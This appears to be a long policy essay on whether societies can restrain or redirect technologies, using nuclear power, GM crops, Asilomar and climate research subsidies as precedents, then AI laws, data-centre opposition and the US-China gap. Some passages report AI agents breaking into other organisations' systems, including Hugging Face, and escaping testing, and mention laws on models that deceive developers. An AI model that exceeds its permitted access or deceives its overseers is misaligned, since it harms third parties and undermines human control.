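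Restraint in building nuclear reactors also held back the technology. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023), also of AI Impacts, explains that reactors, like most new technologies, at first became cheaper as companies built more of them, but that their cost rose from about 1970. Companies that built fewer plants had fewer chances to learn, so reactors stayed expensive, which gave companies another reason not to build them.

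Other countries went ahead with nuclear power, and China and India are each building ten or more reactors. The restraint has lasted for decades in Italy and the United States but is weakening elsewhere. Japan has restarted some of the reactors it shut after Fukushima, and Belgium's parliament voted in 2025 to repeal its phase-out.

Barnett and colleagues reply that nuclear power was easy to give up because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams provide the same electricity for nearly the same price. This explains a good deal, but it also narrows their thesis, because the course of a technology then depends on whether it has a good substitute, and many do.

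### Genes, crops and clones

European governments also slowed the spread of genetically modified crops. The European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004. Since then, European farmers have grown only one on a significant scale, an insect-resistant maize planted mostly in Spain. In 2015, more than half of the member states used a new law to ban growing such crops in all or part of their territory.

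Farmers in the United States, Brazil and Argentina went ahead with genetically modified crops, and Europe buys their modified soybeans to feed its animals. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) combined earlier studies and found that the crops raised yields by 22 percent and farmers' profits by 68 percent on average. European farmers probably lost less than that, because the gains were larger in developing countries. Some research also left Europe, as when the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant science business to North Carolina in 2012. Europe changed what its farmers planted and where companies did their research, but did not stop other countries from developing the crops.

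Researchers themselves held back work on recombinant DNA, a technique that joins genes from different organisms. In 1974, a group of leading American biologists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments that might create a dangerous microbe. Biologists largely complied. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, they agreed to resume most of the work in laboratories with suitable containment. The following year, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into rules for the researchers it funded.

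Some scientists found ways around those rules. In 1978, a Harvard team that wanted to copy the human insulin gene had to travel to a high-security laboratory in England. Genentech and its partners instead assembled the gene from chemicals, which was less restricted, and they produced human insulin first. By the early 1980s the NIH had relaxed most of the restrictions because the feared accidents had not happened. The pause delayed some research groups by a year or two and had little effect on the industry that followed.

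Asilomar is the most encouraging precedent for pacing, but it had advantages that AI lacks. The field was small, most researchers depended on public grants, and few companies yet had money at stake. The biologists could also describe the experiments they wanted to postpone. The pause was easier to accept because it had a clear purpose, to work out containment rules, and ended when that was done.

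Human cloning is the one exception that Barnett and colleagues accept. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, many countries have since banned cloning people, and nobody has credibly reported a cloned child. Barnett and colleagues point out that a cloned child would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage, so the temptation was never strong. This is a fair answer, since AI earns money within months.

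### Were these technologies worth less than they seemed?

The objection about cloning applies to other technologies too. If nobody could have made much money from a technology, leaving it alone is weak evidence of restraint. Korzekwa calls this the biggest reason to doubt that his group's cases show strong resistance to temptation.

In AI Impacts' calculation for American nuclear power, the saving of $16 billion a year comes from replacing coal. Compared with natural gas plants, which American power companies could usually build instead, the direct saving is roughly zero. Most of the remaining benefit is cleaner air and a more stable climate, which reactor owners are not paid for. A company that decided against building a reactor may have done so simply because it made business sense.

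Two other cases have the same weakness. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight might prevent $1 trillion to $10 trillion of damage a year from global warming, at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. No government has done it, but the benefit would be spread across the world, and most of the damage lies in the future. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought forward the Covid vaccines by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but it is unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna would have earned more.

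The objection is weaker when a country closes plants that already work. Most of the cost of nuclear power is construction, which German companies had already paid for by 2011. AI Impacts' study cites an American estimate that electricity from an existing reactor costs $29 per megawatt-hour, compared with $65 or more from coal. Germany and the companies that owned the plants therefore gave up an immediate saving. But the sum was small for a country of Germany's size. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about ten times the yearly operating cost of closing half of Germany's reactors.

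Weapons are a harder test of whether governments will hold back a technology, because the government itself gains the advantage. Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons the proper comparison with AI, since nothing else does what nuclear weapons do. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments undertook or considered, most of which were abandoned. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Some countries that gave up their programmes, such as South Korea and Taiwan, could rely on American protection instead, but South Africa dismantled bombs it had already built.

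The most powerful countries never gave up their nuclear weapons. Restraint kept the bomb from most of the world for decades but did nothing to prevent its invention. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing an innovation is generally easier than preventing its spread, because once a technology has been invented, the designs exist and everyone can see the benefits. Nuclear weapons were an exception, partly because the material for them is scarce and hard to produce. The spread of frontier AI could be limited in a similar way if governments can control the chips, but it will be much harder to contain if the most capable models are free to download.

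These cases contradict Barnett and colleagues' broad claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in the same way whatever it chooses. Voters and regulators kept whole countries out of a valuable industry for 30 years or more. The cases don't contradict the narrow claim, because none is an example of every major power going without a technology that had no substitute and offered its owner quick, very large gains.

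Korzekwa adds two reasons AI would be harder to restrain than nuclear power. First, an inspector can recognise a reactor long before it is finished, but a data centre that trains a frontier model looks much like one that updates a search engine. Second, halving the number of reactors roughly halves the danger, but if a single AI system could cause a worldwide disaster, restraint in nine countries out of ten would not be enough.

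Believing that a technology is inevitable may also weaken restraint. The historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, quoted in Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), point out that such beliefs have real consequences when influential people hold them. Barnett and colleagues, for instance, conclude that since full automation is coming anyway, engineers may as well help bring it about sooner.

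### How a temporary subsidy can redirect research for good

Redirecting a technology asks less of a government than stopping it, because inventors can keep working and companies can keep selling. Directed technical change is the theory that profits, prices and existing knowledge decide which kinds of technology people invent. The standard model of it for climate policy comes from Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*. Their economy makes its goods from a clean input, such as solar power, and a dirty one, such as coal power. Each scientist chooses which of the two to improve. If success is equally likely in both, the profit from clean research relative to dirty research is

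*(p_c / p_d)^(1/(1 − α)) × (L_c / L_d) × (A_c / A_d)*

where *p* is the price of each input, *L* the number of workers who produce it, *A* the quality of its technology, and *α* the share of income that goes to machines, about one third. The first term draws scientists to whichever input is more expensive, which is usually the one with the worse technology. The second draws them to the larger market. The third draws them to the more advanced technology, because a 10 percent improvement to a good machine is worth more than a 10 percent improvement to a poor one.

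Which pull is stronger depends on how easily one input can replace the other. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, *ε*. It is high for solar and coal power, if companies can store and transport the electricity, and low for things that people need together, such as cars and tyres. Apart from a small correction, the three terms combine into *(A_c / A_d)* raised to the power *(1 − α)(ε − 1)*. The table applies this formula to a clean technology that is half as good as the dirty one.

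| Elasticity *ε* | Profit from clean research, relative to dirty | After a temporary subsidy for clean research |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (close substitutes) | 0.40 | Research stays clean, and dirty production shrinks |
| 1.2 (weak substitutes) | 0.91 | Research stays clean, but dirty production keeps growing slowly |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.26 | Scientists go back to dividing their work between the two |

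When clean and dirty technologies are close substitutes, nobody works on the clean one at first, because clean research pays only 40 percent as much as dirty research. A subsidy of about 150 percent on the profits from clean research would make up the difference. If clean technology then improved by 2 percent a year while dirty technology stood still, it would catch up in 35 years. The government could then end the subsidy, because clean research would pay better without it. If the government waited ten years to start, and dirty technology improved by 2 percent a year in the meantime, the subsidy would have to start at about 230 percent and catching up would take 45 years.

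Acemoglu and colleagues recommend a carbon tax as well, because a research subsidy doesn't reduce the coal people burn today. A carbon tax alone could also redirect research, but in one of their simulations it would have to start 40 times higher than when the government combines it with a subsidy. In a two-country extension of their model, they find that rules in rich countries alone may be enough to prevent a global disaster if clean and dirty energy are close enough substitutes.

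### How much do inventors respond?

Evidence from energy supports the main mechanism. *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp 2002) used American patents from 1970 to 1994 to test whether higher energy prices lead to more energy-saving inventions. Popp measured energy patents as a share of all patents so that a general rise in patenting would not distort the result. In the long run, a 10 percent rise in energy prices increased that share by about 3.5 percent, and more than half of the effect came within five years.

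Energy prices only partly explain how much inventors patented. In most of the fields that Popp describes in a 1999 draft, patenting peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. He attributes this to diminishing returns, as inventors used up the easier ideas. He also found that patenting depended strongly on how useful the existing knowledge was, which he measured using citations between patents. Money therefore attracts more inventors to a field without guaranteeing that they will find anything.

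Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1999) studied air conditioners and water heaters in Sears catalogues from 1958 to 1993. According to the summary in *Fueling the innovative process*, they found little sign that higher energy prices sped up technological progress overall, but as energy prices rose, manufacturers shifted their offerings toward efficient models they already knew how to build.

Aghion and four co-authors (2016) tested the theory on car makers in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*. They compared how patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars ("clean") and patents for combustion engines ("dirty") varied with fuel prices and fuel taxes in the countries where each company sold its cars. When fuel prices were 10 percent higher, companies produced about 10 percent more clean patents and about 6 percent fewer dirty ones. Companies that already had many combustion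 patents tended to keep producing them. In their simulation, fuel prices had to rise by about 40 percent for clean knowledge to overtake dirty knowledge within 15 years.

These studies cover companies, which can hire new people when they change direction. Individual scientists are less flexible. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how biomedical researchers responded to NIH grants on particular topics. Persuading a scientist to move even slightly away from her usual subject took a lot of extra money. But the researchers who pursued these grants tended to be more productive, which may have more than repaid the cost. A government that wants quick results may spend less by training new researchers in a subject than by paying established ones to switch.

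### What does regulation cost in innovation?

Rules written for other purposes can also reduce innovation. French companies with 50 or more employees must meet many extra requirements, such as having a works council with wider powers and a profit-sharing scheme. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found that the share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below that size. A company with 48 employees has less reason to develop a better product if the extra sales would bring it to 50. They estimate that these rules lower innovation across France by 5 to 6 percent.

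The loss was almost entirely in small improvements. An invention that lets a company grow from 48 employees to 52 may not be worth the new duties, but one that lets it grow to 500 still is. Frontier developers are looking for large gains, so such duties would probably do little to slow them.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found much larger effects from the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, which took effect in 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, they followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. Many of the lost apps had few users, but nobody can tell in advance which new app will become popular. Janssen and colleagues estimate that the law cut the benefit users got from apps by about a third in the long run. They did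 not measure what users gained in privacy, so the study can't show whether the law was worth it.

Both studies cover ordinary businesses, many of them small, where a fixed cost can decide whether a product is worth making. A requirement that cost $10 million a year could close a start-up but would take less than 0.02 percent of Anthropic's current sales. The same rule could therefore greatly reduce the number of companies that build on AI without slowing frontier development. This is a reason to exempt small companies, as some AI laws do, although a size limit can make companies just below it hesitate, as in France.

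### Why safety research is not like clean energy

The hopeful result about temporary subsidies depends on clean energy replacing dirty energy. Once solar power is cheap enough, an electricity company can close its coal plant. Safety research complements capability research and can't replace it in this way. A method for detecting whether a model is deceiving its users has no use without a model to test, and no customer would buy the method instead of a model.

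Acemoglu and colleagues find that a temporary subsidy has no lasting effect on how scientists divide their time between technologies that are complements. If the same holds for AI, a government that paid for safety research for ten years and then stopped should expect many of the researchers to go back to capability work. To keep them in safety research, it would have to fund the work permanently or create demand for it through a lasting rule.

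When two technologies are complements, the market also tends to draw researchers toward whichever one lags behind, because it limits the usefulness of the other. This may already be happening with work to reduce everyday errors, which customers pay to avoid. But customers may never offer more for work to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people, even if that work falls far behind capability.

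A closer comparison is the scrubber, a device that removes sulphur dioxide from a coal plant's smoke. It is useless without the plant, and the owner has no reason to buy one unless a law makes pollution expensive. *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp 2003) found that before 1990, when American rules required new plants to install scrubbers that removed a set share of the sulphur, inventors mainly made scrubbers cheaper. After Congress put a price on each ton of sulphur dioxide, inventors produced fewer patents, but the new scrubbers removed more of the pollution. If AI developers responded the same way, requiring a fixed list of tests would make those tests cheaper, while charging developers for the danger that remained would lead to better tests. Such a charge would be much harder to write into law, because an inspector can measure sulphur in a chimney but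 nobody can yet measure the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe.

Some choices within AI resemble the choice between solar and coal. An employer can use software that replaces workers or software that helps them, and needs only one. Developers might also find designs for capable models that are easier to inspect than today's. *Are technologies inevitable* describes how a technology that gains an early lead, often by chance, can keep attracting most of the investment. It also acknowledges that only a few of the possible designs may be useful. If several designs would work about equally well, a temporary subsidy could lead developers to choose a safer one, and it would cost less the sooner it began.

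## What have AI laws and local limits on data centres changed?

American state laws on frontier developers mostly require disclosure. The European Union's law goes further and lets a regulator restrict a model, but none of these laws limits the pace of development or how much compute a developer may use. Separately, towns and states worried about electricity bills, water and noise are refusing permission for data centres, which supply compute.

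### California and New York

California's first attempt, SB 1047, applied to models that took more than 10^26 calculations and $100 million to train. A developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year, be able to shut the model down, and withhold it if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass deaths or $500 million of damage. Most of the industry opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

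A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 calculations and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. They may not punish employees who report serious dangers. The state can't stop a release, and legislators dropped a proposed requirement for outside audits from 2030. The maximum fine is $1 million, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. According to Transformer's *We’re all behind The Curve*, Newsom said the law "does a little, not enough".

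New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After an industry campaign against the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing its text with that of SB 53, as Transformer's *We’re in the dumbest timeline* reported. The final version follows SB 53 closely and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. But it gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and creates a state office to oversee them. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

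It is hard to tell so far whether SB 53 has changed developers' conduct. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published safety frameworks before the law existed, so it mainly made those frameworks binding. A developer that ignores its own framework now risks a fine, but it can also write a less demanding one. California will not publish its first summary of incident reports until 2027.

Those reports may also miss some of the events that worry people most. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if someone is hurt or killed. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was injured when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI's duty to report the break-in would probably depend on how one reads that clause.

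Without audits, the state relies mostly on what developers tell it. Californian legislators returned to the problem with two other bills. SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and give developers with a certificate some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any general-purpose model sold in the EU, wherever its developer is based. Since August 2025, developers have had to document their models, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10^25 calculations, must also test for and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

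The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The percentage applies to the previous year's turnover, so the threat is weaker for companies that grow fast. In 2026, the limit for Anthropic is about $138 million, less than it earned in a day in the third quarter. In 2027, the limit will be about $1.5 billion if Anthropic's fourth-quarter turnover matches its third.

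These powers faced their first test in October, when the Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had broken into other organisations' systems, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. Some argue that it covers only models already on the market, and these agents were still in testing. A Commission official replied in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. If a court rejected that reading, the Act would not apply to a developer's most capable models until the developer began to sell them.

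Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, sent both companies further questions in early November. She confirmed in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that they had reported incidents, as the Act requires. However, she still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The reporting duty has therefore given the regulator some of the information it would otherwise have had to request. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission's action in late November as questioning.

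The Act also covers high-risk uses of AI, such as deciding whom to hire or who gets a loan. Companies and several governments pressed for more time to comply. A law that took effect in July 2026 moved most of the duties for these uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. The delay helps banks, employers and their software suppliers much more than it helps frontier developers, whose duties stayed in place.

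The same law added a ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. It has applied since 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The EU may have been able to add this ban while postponing other rules because the victims are easy to identify and no large company depends on making such images.

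### Do the rules keep models out of Europe?

A developer can avoid the AI Act by keeping a model out of Europe, but not by moving its head office. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research group, compared the release of 375 language models in the EU and the United Kingdom with their release in the United States between June 2018 and May 2026. tportal's summary of the results, *Zašto Europa kaska za SAD-om*, reports that developers delayed or withheld at least 11 percent of the models in the EU and 7 percent in the United Kingdom. Meta held back the most, delaying or withholding 26 percent of its models in the EU. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached EU users of its web application 71 days late.

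GovAI attributes 56 of 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation. It blames data protection law more than the AI Act, which is too recent to have had much effect in these data. Britain has nearly the same data protection law as the EU but had fewer delays. The researchers think EU authorities enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applies to language models. If they are right, clearer guidance could prevent some delays without weakening the law.

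These delays affected where people could use a model but did not slow its development. Anthropic had already trained Claude 3 Opus and was selling it elsewhere.

American decisions have also cut off or delayed Europeans' access. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5. *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026) describes the order as a warning to Europe. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency waited more than three months for Anthropic's Mythos 5, partly because of White House restrictions. Anyone counting late European releases after May 2026 as an effect of EU regulation would need to exclude cases like these.

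### The attempt to override the states

Congress can pass laws that override state laws, which is called preemption. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI rules, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

President Trump then tried to act without Congress through an executive order on 11 December 2025. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied states with "onerous" AI laws part of the money from a federal broadband programme. Transformer called the order possibly unconstitutional and noted that the AI industry had not asked for it, since court battles would make the rules less certain for companies. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one puts pressure on states through the threat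 of lawsuits or lost funding.

Such pressure worked in some states. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia proposed requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A committee approved his bill, HB 286, without dissent. The White House then wrote to the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable bill", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June, Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator with 69.5 percent of the primary vote, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

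Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring. xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with one that mainly requires notifying the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which defends state AI laws, objects that the new law drops important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Legislators in Illinois (SB 315) and Connecticut (SB 5) also took up AI bills. Connecticut's governor signed SB 5 even though the CCIA, an association of technology companies, had asked him to veto it.

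Congress returned to the question in June 2026, when Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed overriding state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the proposal. Trahan and Obernolte then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding requirements for developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. Disclosure and incident reporting are also the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

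In November, the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. Trahan, a Democrat, has since rewritten the bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build new models with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. In early December 2026, the states' AI laws still stood after 18 months of attempts to override them.

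Industry's best argument for a single national law is the cost of following many different ones. In Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Matt Schruers, who leads the CCIA, gives the example of laws that require companies to check users' ages but limit the personal information they can use to do so. He adds that small companies might leave states where compliance is too hard. The CCIA estimates that overriding state laws would bring the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, but this figure depends on assumptions the CCIA chose itself.

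The argument is fairly strong for a small company whose chatbot has users in all 50 states. It is much weaker for frontier developers, because New York copied most of its law from California. A developer that has written a safety framework for one state can use it in the other.

### Political money and the White House Accord

Companies have also spent on elections. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, back Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns. The network started in 2025 with more than $100 million. One of its first advertising campaigns opposed Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

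These sums are large for politics but small for the companies. Anthropic earns $20 million in less than three hours. A developer that expected a law to cost it even one week of sales would have reason to spend far more, so spending to date doesn't show how much companies would pay to stop a strict law.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to supervise the work. California had dropped an auditor requirement from SB 53, so on paper the companies have agreed to more than the state requires.

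But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". If an auditor found that a company had skipped its tests, the accord would give the government no power to fine the company or stop the release. None of its reported terms limits compute or the pace of development. It might still matter in a lawsuit, where a victim's lawyer could ask why a company had broken a promise its chief executive made at the White House.

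### How much have local limits stopped?

An opinion piece in The Brussels Times repeats a widely cited figure, that local opposition blocked or delayed 75 American data centre projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The figure comes from *Q1 2026* by Data Center Watch, a group owned by the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs. PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion* gives the group's total for 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) gives its count for the second quarter. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives third-quarter figures from another firm, Relae.

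| Period | Who counted | What they counted | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | Not given | About $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 | About $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July to September 2026 | Relae | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |

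Relae leaves out projects that are only delayed, so the fall from 45 projects to 16 does not mean that opposition weakened. By Relae's count, cancellations more than doubled from seven in the same quarter of 2025. Local governments stopped 11 of the 16 projects, and developers withdrew the other five.

The $198 billion for the first half of 2026 overstates the investment that opponents stopped, because some of the delayed projects will go ahead and a developer refused in one town may build the same data centre in the next. The figure is about a quarter of the $745 billion that Tom's Hardware expects the large cloud companies to spend that year, but a project's announced value covers several years of spending.

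Residents have practical reasons to object. In Abilene, Texas, where Oracle is building a campus for OpenAI, rents have risen by nearly 50 percent. The campus will need about 100 people to run it by one estimate, or 1,000 by Oracle's. But the city's sales tax revenue has also risen by a third. A poll cited in The Brussels Times found that about two thirds of Americans oppose building data centres. More than 500 counties and towns restricted or banned them in 2026, according to ABI Research's *2026 U.S. Midterm Elections to Slow New Data Center Construction* (2026).

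### The Texas pause

Texas has more planned data centres than any other state. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott stopped the state's grid operator, ERCOT, from approving new data centre connections until it had audited the requests. In September he also stopped the state's environmental regulator from issuing permits. BloombergNEF analysts warned in August that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data centre load (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

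Many of the data centres that the pause held up might never have been built anyway. Companies had asked ERCOT to connect 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) quotes the chairman of the state's utility commission as saying that a lot of this load "will not actually come here". A company looking for one site can apply for several and build on whichever gets power first.

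The environmental regulator resumed its reviews in mid-November, and the first permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project. ERCOT's hold on grid connections continues until its audit, due on 10 December. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship in November, has promised a new moratorium from 19 January until the legislature passes protections for residents.

Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) forecasts that American companies will add 121 gigawatts of data centre capacity between 2027 and 2030. If the new Texas pause lasts until September 2027, it would delay about 3 gigawatts, or 2.5 percent of that. If it lasts another year, the country would have 170 gigawatts at the end of 2029 instead of 177, a difference of about three months' growth at the forecast's average rate. Most of the delayed capacity would still open by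 the end of 2030.

Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, gives a much larger figure of 159 gigawatts, which is the planned capacity in the nine states whose governor or governor-elect supports a pause. The two estimates differ mainly because Thomas counts all announced projects, while Rystad gives speculative ones little or no weight. Rystad also finds that only 16 percent of the capacity it expects still needs approval. Rystad's estimate is the better guide to what will happen to compute, provided that governors leave approved projects alone and agencies clear the backlog within about two months. If agencies took six to eight months, the delayed capacity would grow from 3 gigawatts to about 7.

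### Slower or somewhere else?

Demand for data centres has kept growing. Customers leased a record 18 gigawatts worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, 13.5 of them in North America, according to TechRadar's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (2026). InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026) reports that three of the four busiest markets were in Texas, although the state's pause on new connections covered two of the quarter's three months. The pause may even have encouraged some of those leases, because it makes sites that are already connected more valuable.

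There are also signs that data centres are moving. In Europe, the Nordic countries' share of leased capacity rose from under 10 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in 2026, while the combined share of Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin fell to 23 percent. Cheap electricity and a cool climate explain part of this, but Dublin and Amsterdam had also restricted new data centres. ABI Research expects large training clusters to move to remote sites with their own power plants, to federal land, and to the Nordic countries, Canada and the Gulf.

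Moving takes time, though, and does not always work. About half of the planned data centre capacity in Texas would use its own power plants, but the state's pause covered those projects too because their gas turbines need air permits. ABI expects American construction to slow sharply from 2027. Its forecast is bleaker than Rystad's, and it advises suppliers on the risk.

Permits are only one of several causes of delay. Rystad expects slow construction to push nearly a third of the data centre capacity due in 2027 and 2028 past its planned year. Goldman Sachs expects only about 60 percent of the capacity planned for 2027 to open on time, according to Dagens PS's *Motståndet mot datacenter växer*. If a project is already waiting a year for transformers, a six-month wait for a permit may not delay it further.

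A shortage would probably affect frontier developers less than other users of compute. They used less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, and they can outbid most of the companies that use the rest. A shortfall of a few gigawatts in 2028 might therefore raise computing prices for a hospital or a start-up before it reduced the size of a training run at OpenAI.

Higher costs may outlast the pauses. From January, Virginia will require new data centres to commit to 14 years of grid payments and provide security of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, or $1.5 billion for a one-gigawatt campus. Google can afford that, but a developer with land but no customer cannot. Banks have also begun to check for local support before lending. These changes should remove speculative projects and leave more of the market to the largest companies.

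### Did the incentives defeat the rules?

Barnett and colleagues' thesis that economic incentives determine the course of AI fits much of the legislative record. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act would have banned the release of very risky models, but neither ban survived. California dropped audits, New York cut its fines by 90%, and Colorado gave up its testing duties before a judge had heard the case. The remaining requirements cost a frontier developer little, and companies have less reason to fight a law that requires them to publish a document many had already written. The survival of these requirements is therefore weak evidence that governments can overcome the incentives.

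But incentives do not explain every outcome. A national override would have been worth a great deal to the industry, yet it failed to get one from a Republican Congress even with the White House's support. SB 53 became a model for New York within three months, and the leading federal bill has moved toward stricter rules and once again includes audits. Politics also changed. According to Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice in November.

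The weakening also had causes other than commercial pressure. Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored smaller models was reasonable, whatever else influenced him. The EU postponed its high-risk duties partly because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready.

The European Commission may provide a better test than any of the American laws of the claim that incentives always outweigh regulation, because it already has the power to restrict a model. If it found a serious breach, the claim would be hard to maintain if the Commission restricted a leading model despite the cost to European businesses, but would look stronger if it settled for a fine worth a day's sales.

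Opponents of data centres have so far blocked more than supporters of AI safety laws have, with much less money. They can point to higher electricity bills, and the councils they elect decide on permits. People who fear an AI catastrophe are warning about a possible harm, and developers don't need a permit to train a more dangerous model in a data centre that is already running.

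## If the United States slowed down, would China overtake it?

Since 2023, the most capable AI model in the world has always been American. How much American developers could slow down without losing this lead depends on how far behind Chinese developers are and how much of China's progress comes from following American developers.

### How far behind is China?

From 2023 to 2025, the best Chinese models trailed the best American models by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Its researchers combine each model's results on many tests into one score. For each day, they take the best Chinese model's score and check how long ago the best American model was last at that level. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024, so the gap reached 14 months.

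The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026 and found it about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's model nearly matched the best American ones in mathematics but did worse in cybersecurity, programming and abstract reasoning. CAISI also says the gap is widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that an independent index shows a steady gap, and that CAISI probably has a political agenda.

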